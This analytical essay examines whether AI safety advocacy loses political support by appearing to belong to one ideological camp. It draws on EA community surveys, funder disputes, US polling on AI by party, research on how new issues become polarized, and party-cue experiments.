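# Whether AI safety loses political support by seeming to belong to one ideological camp

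## The claim, and what would show it to be true

AI safety efforts are organised attempts to get governments and companies to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, through laws, testing, standards or limits on development. Advocates worry most that AI systems could escape human control, or could help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Nonprofit groups, academics, a few wealthy donors and some employees of AI companies do most of the work.

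Many of these people came to the subject through either the web forum LessWrong or effective altruism (EA). In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes LessWrong as the place in the 2010s where people took human-level AI seriously before the mainstream did. Its users, who call themselves rationalists, set out to think clearly and catch their own biases. EA is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation, and it is a major source of funding and staff for AI safety.

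Critics of AI safety efforts, and a fair number of advocates, think this shared background does political damage. They fear perceived ideological narrowness, meaning the belief, true or not, that a cause's people, money and aims come from one political or social camp.

The claim is that the same AI safety proposals, made at the same time, would have won more political support if people of more mixed politics had put them forward. This is hard to test because it didn't happen. Political support includes public approval, legislators' votes, enacted law, and the survival of that law when power changes hands. A proposal can have one of these without the others, as when a bill polls well but dies in committee. So the claim may be true of votes but not of public opinion, or the effect may be real but small. The effect may also be limited to one party. An image that repels Republicans could attract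 Democrats, and the net effect on support would then depend on who holds power.

### Where a narrow image could come from

The most obvious evidence is the politics of the people involved. The latest EA Survey figures on politics are from 2024, when 2,078 people took part. About 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% chose libertarian. By comparison, 26% of US adult citizens were left of centre in YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll in late 2024. The comparison is rough because the EA Survey also includes people outside the US.

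Nobody knows the movement's true make-up, so nobody can check whether the survey sample matches it. Less committed members probably respond less often, and turnout fell by roughly 40% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, the left share of respondents shrank and the centre-left share grew. The researchers could trace 228 people who had called themselves left in 2022, and 61 of them had moved to the centre-left, which is still in the same camp.

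The larger problem with using an EA survey is that many people in AI safety no longer call themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), came closer to the right population. It covered about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 EAs from outside that field, nearly all of whom were recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Around 80% of the EAs called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with only around 55% of the alignment researchers. The technical staff are therefore less left-wing than the EA figures suggest, but both groups had almost no conservatives, with four among the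 researchers and two among the EAs.

Money is a second source of the image. The argument centres on Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and on Open Philanthropy, which recommended grants for it to make. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this mattered little, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and his team had searched for years and found few proposals good enough to recommend.

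Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He put Good Ventures' share at 95% or more of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser rejected, and argued that Good Ventures' reluctance gave founders a strong reason not to work with the right. He also thought the funders had partly caused the shortage of good proposals, because their earlier choices had shaped whom they knew. This is hard to settle from outside, because a funder that has rarely backed conservatives will see few conservative applicants whether or not it would now fund them. Good Ventures has become open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, case by case.

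People may also judge AI safety's politics by the other causes its supporters back. EA also directs money to global poverty and farm animals, and nearly half of the 2024 respondents were vegan or vegetarian. These priorities don't match the ordinary left's very well. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that over a third of respondents put climate change near the top, while a similar share wanted to give it little or nothing. Some people inside AI safety worry more about colleagues who post their opinions on housing, feminism or the Middle East, because readers who dislike those opinions may associate AI risk with them. The causes a movement leaves out also affect its image. Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the AI safety community has long feared that taking up ordinary worries such as job loss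 and surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation.

AI safety can also seem to belong to one camp because of which politicians take it up, something advocates only partly control. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a safety bill introduced by a Democratic state senator in California, became associated with the Democratic Party, whatever the politics of the people who had worked on them.

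### The chain from image to lost support

For any of this to cost support, four things have to happen in turn.

| Link | What would break it |
|---|---|
| People notice that AI safety efforts and a political camp go together | Most voters, or most legislators, cannot name a camp when someone asks them who is behind the proposals |
| They dislike the camp | Those who make the connection feel neutral or warm towards it |
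| They change their view of the policy | The same proposal gets the same support in an experiment whoever its sponsor is |
| Legislators or officials act differently | Votes, vetoes and repeals stay the same whatever officials think of the advocates |

The first link looks very weak for EA among the general public, because few people recognise the name. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also runs the EA Survey, questioned about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a phrase the researchers had invented. Only 1–2% could explain what EA meant on lenient marking, and about 1% on strict marking. Only 4% claimed to know Open Philanthropy, and about as many people claimed to know William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, as claimed to know a made-up name.

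EA's image cannot directly sway the 98% of voters who have never encountered it. AI safety could still lose political support in two ways. Voters may associate it with a broader camp that they do know, such as Democrats or Silicon Valley. Or EA's image may influence officials, their staff and journalists rather than voters. Awareness of EA was higher among people with high incomes and graduates of elite universities, and much of official Washington comes from these groups.

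In that survey, dislike of EA was less common than the claim requires. Of the few people who knew of EA, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Ratings were lower among those who had heard of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, promoted EA before the exchange collapsed. The researchers then read a short description of EA to everyone else. Among Democrats, 67% reacted positively and 4% negatively; among Republicans, 50% and 10%. Republicans had also become less favorable since the previous summer. But the description was mostly about charity and gave no hint of the members' politics, so these answers measure reactions to EA's ideas, and reactions to EA as an ideological camp could be much worse.

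The third link involves party cues, which are information about which party or politician backs a policy. People may use these cues instead of judging the policy itself. A voter who knows nothing about EA can still hear that "Biden's AI rules" are under attack and draw a conclusion from Biden's name.

A safety bill could also seem partisan because of issue ownership, the public's habit of trusting one party more than the other on a given subject. If Democrats owned AI, people would associate the bill with them before looking at its sponsors. In autumn 2026, pollsters disagreed about which party owned the issue. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In Quinnipiac University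 Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), independents sided with Democrats on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) gave Democrats a small edge in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Neither party had a firm hold on AI in particular. Most of these results lean Democratic, but voters were leaning that way on nearly everything, and Quinnipiac had Democrats ahead by 51% to 39% in the race for the House.

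On the last link, a legislator who is as indifferent to EA as the public may still vote against a bill because a party leader, donor or colleague has described its backers as belonging to the other side. Evidence for this has to come from what officials said and did in each case, and officials often give several reasons at once.

### What else could explain the same losses

Suppose a safety bill fails and most Republicans vote against it. Several other forces would produce the same result.

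Industry lobbying is the most familiar alternative explanation. Companies that would bear a law's costs tend to fight it no matter who wrote it. If lobbying explains a bill's defeat, opposition should rise and fall with the bill's cost, so a sponsor who removes an expensive clause should gain votes even if the same advocates still support the bill. The two explanations are harder to separate when lobbyists use the advocates' ideological image against the bill. Both are then partly right, and the question is whether the same lobbying would have failed if the advocates weren't identified with one camp.

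If general dislike of regulation is the cause, there should be a partisan gap (the percentage-point difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer) on any strict rule, including rules that no EA-funded group has campaigned for. If concern about competition with China is the cause, people should resist anything that slows American AI companies but object much less to, say, rules on chatbots for children.

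A president's position can move a party on its own. In September 2026 Donald Trump played down concern about AI and argued that the US had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026), so the two explanations are hard to separate in his case. Republican voters had not simply followed him. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats, even though 42% of Republicans thought Trump's priority was innovation and only 28% thought it was safety. But "safety" is an easy word to choose in a poll, and a Republican member of Congress has more to fear from Trump than a voter has. If officials are responding to the president's view, they should change position when he does, even if the advocates for AI safety stay the same.

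Some people who work on AI safety reject the claim because they think any issue that enough Americans care about turns partisan, whatever its advocates do. The US has two parties and no coalition governments, and its primary elections reward candidates who emphasize disagreements. On this view, AI looked bipartisan because few voters were paying attention. If that is right, recruiting conservatives will not keep the issue neutral for long, and advocates would do better to get laws passed quietly while most people still find the subject boring.

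This view predicts that the gap between the parties will widen as attention grows, at about the same pace whether a cause has broad or narrow leadership. An issue that stayed prominent for years and kept cross-party support would count against it. So would a gap that opened just after a camp's involvement became news, while public attention to the issue held steady.

This rests on an older dispute about whether leaders change voters' views or only show voters where the parties stand. Saunders contrasts the two accounts in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. The first goes back to the political scientists Carmines and Stimson. The second is a reading of the 1970s to 1990s in which voters already held consistent views and moved once the parties had made their positions clear. If the second is right, support for a proposal depends less on its advocates' camp than on whether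 it fits what voters already believe.

### Four partisan triggers

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied the years 2019 to 2022, when AI was not a partisan issue, to find out what might make it one. They describe four partisan triggers, features of a debate that can activate party loyalties or leave them dormant: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the issue falls under.

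Part of their evidence is a weak survey. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators and got 129 replies, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators, and every percentage for Democrats is based on about forty people. Legislators who answer an unsolicited email about AI are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues. Among those who replied, the two parties agreed on generalities. About 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

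The case studies, which follow laws through committee and floor debates in three states, show where such agreement ended. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on the software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the bias did not exist or was speculative. The supporters then turned to secrecy, complaining that nobody could see inside the "black box". They dropped the demand for proof that the tools were free from bias, and a legislature with a large Republican majority passed the bill unanimously. Two years later in Colorado, the debate over a bill on AI in insurance pricing stayed on discrimination, and the vote split along party lines. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI attracts support from both parties when it looks like a new problem, but divides them when it looks like part of an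 existing dispute.

In Illinois, party support changed with the policy tool. In 2019 both parties backed a law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and get their consent. In 2021 a block of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires, though it had no enforcement attached. The survey also found a party gap over policy tools, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, against 38% of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats took a weak rule as a first step and Republicans took it as a way to head off a stronger one. This matters for the claim about image, since support for AI safety efforts could split by party simply because the proposals became stricter, even if the same people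 made them throughout.

Of the four triggers, the stakeholder trigger is closest to perceived ideological narrowness. Two Colorado bills suggest that the choice of witnesses may affect party support, but the bills differed in too many other ways to credit the witnesses alone. At the 2021 insurance hearings, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups faced ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and Republicans were divided. In the survey, too, both parties ranked academics equally high as people to hear from on AI's ethical and social effects. However, the facial recognition bill dealt with government use of AI, while the insurance bill dealt with private business. The insurers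 were also experienced lobbyists, while the main facial recognition company was a newcomer.

The partisan gap also varied by policy area. Asked about police use of AI, 51% of Democratic legislators and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits; on personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%. Advocates can take advantage of such differences by moving an issue into a policy area where it is likely to get more support, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. The Colorado bill of 2022 did this by combining schools with policing. Idaho legislators who had opposed their state's bill began to take an interest after a witness described a lawsuit over algorithms in its Medicaid programme, even though the witness came from the American Civil Liberties Union, a group with a liberal reputation. It probably helped that the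 bail industry, which stood to lose business to the software, was lobbying for the same bill.

None of these laws concerned severe risks from advanced AI, and the study's explanation of them does not involve EA. Jacobson and colleagues also selected only bills that passed. Their sample therefore excludes any bill that failed before reaching a vote because of its sponsor's reputation, and a narrow image would have harmed those bills most.

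## What American voters of each party want done about AI

If AI safety efforts had already lost Republican voters' support by seeming left-wing, polls should show Republicans less worried about AI than Democrats, or less willing to regulate it. The parties were equally worried in 2025, and Republicans were more worried before that. The partisan gap on regulation is under 10 points when pollsters ask whether safety should come before speed or innovation, and 20 points or more when they ask about the government's record or about working with other countries.

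### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and then levelled off. It was again 52% in June 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

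While the total held steady, the parties moved in opposite directions. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The share of Republicans fell nine points after 2023, to 50%. According to Tech Brew (2025), the Republican share had been about 15 points higher than the Democratic share in both 2021 and 2023.

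This doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim, that the movement's politics put Republicans off worrying about AI. The decline after 2023 fits it better, because Biden's executive order linked AI rules to his party that autumn. But Trump also returned to office in those two years, and people tend to feel better about where the country is heading when their own party runs it. Pew's question is also very broad, so someone could answer "more concerned" because of chatbots in schools and have no opinion about severe risks.

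McClain and Park break down the June 2026 answers by age but not by party, so the party series ends in June 2025. The total has stayed flat since then, but the party gap could still have changed. Between 2023 and 2025, a 13-point gap disappeared while the total changed by only two points. The closest later evidence is a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), in which 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Because these figures combine "somewhat" and "very" risky, they could hide a difference between the parties in how risky they think AI is.

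### Rules for AI companies

In polls, large majorities of both parties say AI safety should come before speed or innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 80% of registered voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. That share was only six points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The age gap was much wider, with 66% of voters under 30 choosing protection compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

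In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The gap between the parties was nine points. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the US ahead in technology and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

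Democrats and Republicans differ more on the government's record. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

| Answer | Poll and date | Sample | Sponsor | Dem. % | Rep. % | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | Pew Research Center | 51 | 50 | 1 |
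| Protect the public interest over promoting innovation | Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Fox News | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Prioritise safety over innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | None named | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Maintain safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 88 | 79 | 9 |
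| Coordinate with other countries, not act independently | Balara, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Fox News | About 60 | About 40 | About 20 |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | University of Pennsylvania | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Develop AI with a broad group of allies | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 58 | 30 | 28 |

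Part of the 24-point gap in the Annenberg survey probably reflects opinions of Trump. He was president when the survey ran, so a Democrat could say "too little" out of dislike for him, and a Republican who wanted stricter rules might hesitate to criticise him. Independents, most of whom also disapprove of Trump, were close to the Democrats at 72%. A general Republican dislike of regulation would produce the same pattern, but only 8% of all respondents said the government had done too much, so most of the Republicans who did not answer "too little" were probably content with current policy.

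Support for a safeguard can be so high that both parties must share it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If Republicans made up three in ten of those adults, and everyone who withheld support was a Republican, a small majority of Republicans would still have been in favour.

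In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Most respondents (73%) were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But the public ranks the dangers differently than many AI safety advocates do, with 52% worrying more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worrying more about AI agents acting on their own.

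By spring 2023, Democratic and Republican local elected officials largely agreed about AI's effects but disagreed about policy. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. Among officials of similar age, education and background, Democrats and Republicans differed by a statistically significant amount on only 2 of 17 questions about what AI would do, but on 14 of 16 questions about policy.

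The widest of those policy gaps was on universal basic income, which the parties had already argued about for reasons that had little to do with AI. On a five-point scale, Democrats and Republicans were about 1.7 points apart on basic income and about 0.6 apart on rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of the fifteen specific policies, and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically, so small differences between policies deserve little weight. But the large gap on basic income supports the view of Jacobson and colleagues that AI divides the parties most when it becomes part of an existing dispute.

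Hatz and colleagues also found that a majority of Republican officials supported regulating AI in 2023, a few months before Biden's order, up from less than half in 2022. Support appeared to rise more among Republican officials than among Democratic ones, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

### Trust in the regulator

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI changed when the presidency did. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence:

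| Little or no confidence in | Year | Dem. % | Rep. % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54 | 70 |
| | 2026 | 74 | 61 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 |
| | 2026 | 65 | 53 |

Democrats moved further than Republicans. The parties had agreed about companies but ended up 12 points apart. Trump's close relations with the large AI companies could explain this split, since respondents may have come to see the industry as his ally.

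Another Pew survey, from March 2025, suggests that people answer questions about "the US" with its current government in mind. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to do so, at 54%, compared with 33% of Republicans.

Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do, but most of them doubt the government that would carry it out, which Republicans trust more. A bill that gives new powers to a federal agency could therefore lose Democratic votes under Trump and Republican votes under a Democratic successor, even if its advocates stayed the same.

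### Other countries and the race with China

Democrats and Republicans disagree more when a question mentions other countries. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In Gallup's survey, Democrats were also much more likely than Republicans to favor working with a broad group of allies, but only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to develop AI alone. The answer choices probably explain much of the difference between the polls. Gallup offered a middle option of working with a smaller group of America's closest allies, while Fox offered only two options and referred to "other countries", which respondents could take to include China. Anderson and Bishop found that 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI properly.

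In a September 2026 Politico Poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that danger by slowing down and perhaps losing ground to other countries. Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

Gallup's respondents accepted slower AI development by a wide margin, but the question did not mention that a rival might overtake the US. If it had, many would have felt torn, because 79% also said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

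A change of messenger might do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about policy. A Republican who opposes limits on AI because China would ignore them can object on the same grounds whoever proposes them. Conservative advocates would help persuade such voters mainly if they had a more convincing answer about China, or if the voters were more likely to believe the same answer from them. Polls that cover only the policy can't separate those two possibilities.

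### Which party owns the issue

Most voters want rules on AI, but they haven't settled on which party should write them. The New York Times/Siena poll found that voters favoured Republicans on AI, while the Rasmussen Reports poll found that they favoured Democrats. The polls were only a week apart, and opinion probably didn't shift that much in a week. A partisan lean at Rasmussen doesn't explain the difference well either, since its results usually favour Republicans more than most polls do.

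Wording and question order could produce such a difference. Rasmussen's survey also asked whether the government needs to regulate AI or should leave it to the free market, and 64% chose regulation, up from 61% in March. Voters who answered that question first would probably judge the parties on regulation, which favors Democrats. Voters asked only about "AI" might think of economic growth or China and prefer Republicans.

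Many voters also have no real preference, so small changes in a question can create or remove a lead. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which party would do a better job on AI, 42% said Democrats, 29% said Republicans, 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion. On each of the other six issues, at most 6% gave no opinion. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was about the size of their lead in the race for the House, while they led by 24 points on health care, an issue on which voters have favored them for decades.

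Questions that name politicians produce far larger gaps. In the Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues tested, with immigration, inflation and the economy at 75 or 76, but it was nearly three times the gap among the same respondents on whether the government had done too little. The two questions differ in more than the names, so comparing them isn't a clean test of party cues, but it suggests how much naming a president could divide a debate about AI.

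Republicans had not yet formed a firm view of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Democrats had mostly decided, with 86% disapproving. Republican opinion could therefore shift more than Democratic opinion if Trump makes AI a test of loyalty.

### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

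Voters also hold beliefs about AI and the economy that politicians could appeal to. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then predicted how a company's adoption of generative AI would affect profits, demand, product quality, prices, workers' skills, wages, hiring, and inequality between people in the same occupation.

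The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers, and settled on four groups.

| Group | Share | What members expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, cuts wages and hiring, raises prices and lowers quality, so that only companies gain |
| Complementers | 33.5% | It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, although prices rise and hiring falls |
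| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference |

Regulating AI and retraining workers were popular in every group. But Substituters, who believe AI replaces workers, were more likely than Complementers, who believe it complements them, to choose taxing and regulating AI and to want less immigration. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. American Substituters were also more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters leaned towards the left-wing New Democratic Party, so the belief that AI replaces workers is not inherently right-wing.

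In late 2023, the Americans who most wanted to restrain AI leaned Republican, but the Republican president now wants to speed it up. Borwein and colleagues call it an open question how long Republican leaders who favor faster AI development can coexist with a base inclined to see AI as a threat. They suggest that Republican politicians might redirect this anxiety towards immigration, as populist parties did with anxiety about earlier automation. Many Republican voters would then remain worried about AI, but their worry would not produce votes for AI safety laws.

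These findings are limited because the respondents came from an opt-in panel, the data are unweighted, and about a sixth of the sample was excluded for incomplete answers. Researchers also choose the number of groups in this kind of analysis partly by judgement. More importantly, the survey covered jobs and prices but not loss of control or biological weapons.

The political pattern may also have changed since 2023. In the Annenberg survey in early 2026, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Annenberg asked about people's own jobs and Borwein's questions were about the economy, so the results don't show a reversal, but they make the 2023 pattern a poor guide to the present. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, announced a project to track the four groups. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking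 Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months.

Voters may agree more easily on retraining. Northeastern University reported that the same research team found support for it across party lines, well ahead of the other responses to AI job loss that the team offered. But people who support retraining don't necessarily support limits on AI development, and Complementers who liked retraining were less keen on such limits.

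### How wording, sponsors and low interest affect the numbers

Advocacy groups publish some of the most quoted figures. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reported that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" on AI, while 6% preferred no regulation. In toss-up House districts, the figures were 81% and 8%. The institute campaigns for government oversight of AI, and its question favoured that position. Few people want any powerful product to go entirely unregulated, and voters who wanted very light rules had to choose guardrails.

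Yet Fox News and Gallup found almost exactly the same figure as the 81% here, and neither campaigns for AI safety, so sponsorship alone can't explain the result. All three questions made people choose between safety and an alternative that sounded careless or commercial, and none named a specific law. A sponsor may influence which questions get asked and which results get published more than it influences the answers to any one question.

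One-sided questions also make the parties look closer than they are, because there is limited room for a gap when four in five people give the same answer. One voter may take a word such as "guardrails" to mean voluntary company standards and another a licensing agency, and both will say yes. Jacobson and colleagues suspected the same kind of pseudo-consensus among state legislators. The parties differ more on the government's record, but even that gap may understate the division over a strict bill, because voters who answer "too little" aren't committing to a particular remedy.

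Some sponsors look for bias in their own surveys. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) published respondents' comments on its survey and reported that some respondents suspected the researchers of favouring AI. The comments offer only modest reassurance about bias, since people who volunteer comments are rarely typical and a question can bias answers without anyone noticing.

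Poll results depend on what a question is about as well as on the answer choices. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* contrasts two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew asked about AI in daily life and found far more concern than excitement. The polls may both be accurate, since people can like a translation app and still dislike the prospect of AI everywhere.

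Low interest is probably the biggest reason for caution. AI ranked 29th among the issues Americans considered most important in a survey by the Democratic analyst David Shor, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (May 2026). Americans have also disliked social media for ten years without much political result, according to the same piece. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the low interest, since 78% of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

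People who rarely think about a subject still answer pollsters' questions about it, but their answers may change once a leader they trust takes a side. Their preferences also put less pressure on politicians. Quinnipiac found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But a Republican who shares that preference and cares more about prices or immigration will probably still vote for a Republican who opposes stricter guardrails.

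## Experiments on whether a messenger's politics changes support

A party-cue experiment tests whether people who reject a policy dislike the policy itself or its backers. Researchers write versions of a policy description that differ only in the sponsor, then randomly assign each person one to read. This makes the groups alike on average, so if support differs by more than sampling error would explain, the sponsor caused the difference.

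*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003. Cohen showed liberal and conservative students either a generous or a stringent welfare policy and told them that 95% of one party in the House of Representatives supported it, along with 10% of the other. Students favoured the policy if their own party supported it, whether it was generous or stringent.

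### The same policy from either party

In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues ran their own version with a national panel of 1,056 people. Some respondents read about a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to emit carbon. Others read about a carbon tax that the government would offset by cutting other taxes. Democratic politicians had long promoted cap-and-trade, while some prominent conservatives favoured the carbon tax. In half the descriptions, House Democrats had proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it. In the rest, the parties were swapped. Respondents then rated their support from −3 to +3.

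| Average support | Democrats propose | Republicans propose | Effect of own party proposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.45 | 0.85 | +0.60 |
| Republican respondents | −0.07 | 0.67 | +0.74 |

The sponsor affected support about twice as much as the choice of policy, since the carbon tax scored only 0.33 higher than cap-and-trade. Republicans did not especially favor the tax, even though it was designed to suit conservatives. The sponsor also affected respondents' willingness to act: 30% of Republicans agreed to email their member of Congress in support when their own party was the sponsor, compared with 22% when Democrats were. Among Democrats, 43% agreed when their own party was the sponsor and 30% when Republicans were.

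The sponsor's party changed who supported the policies much more than it changed total support. The two parties were about 1.5 points apart with Democratic sponsors and about 0.2 apart with Republican sponsors. Average support, counting each party equally, was nearly the same, at 0.69 with Democratic sponsors and 0.76 with Republican sponsors. AI safety efforts with a partisan image could therefore lose a lot of Republican support without much change in their overall poll numbers.

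The descriptions also gave a stronger signal than voters usually get, because each one told respondents whether their own party supported or opposed the policy. Many real bills have a few sponsors from the other party, and most voters never learn who the sponsors are. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Rasmus Skytte took 70 news articles about political proposals, made a version of each without the party cues, and showed them to 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than the effects of the descriptions.

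Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it, may be a better comparison for AI than welfare or carbon prices, because it is also new to voters. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a message at once and estimates the effect of each. When the messenger belonged to their own party, support rose from 3.48 to 3.85 among Republicans and from 5.54 to 5.95 among Democrats, on a scale of 0 to 10. Trust in the messenger rose by more than a point in both parties. So people may distrust a messenger from the other party quite strongly and still change their view of the technology only a little.

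People can also associate a regulator with a party. The Environmental Protection Agency defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden, so Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) could attribute the same scientific arguments to either administration without deceiving anyone. In their experiment with 5,566 people, support for spraying was 26% lower when the arguments were attributed to an administration of the party respondents opposed. Donations to a group campaigning against spraying rose by 15%, but there was no overall effect on what people would pay for citrus products. These results make it more likely that the change of president caused the shifts in trust that Pew found on AI regulation.

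### A scientific journal that endorsed a candidate

Many AI safety groups present themselves as sources of expert advice. The closest test of what happens when such a source takes a political side involves the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

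News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Survey researchers usually consider effects of this size medium to large. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase was too small to distinguish from zero. *Nature* therefore lost far more trust among Trump supporters than it gained among Biden supporters, whereas in the climate experiment gains among one party roughly cancelled losses among the other.

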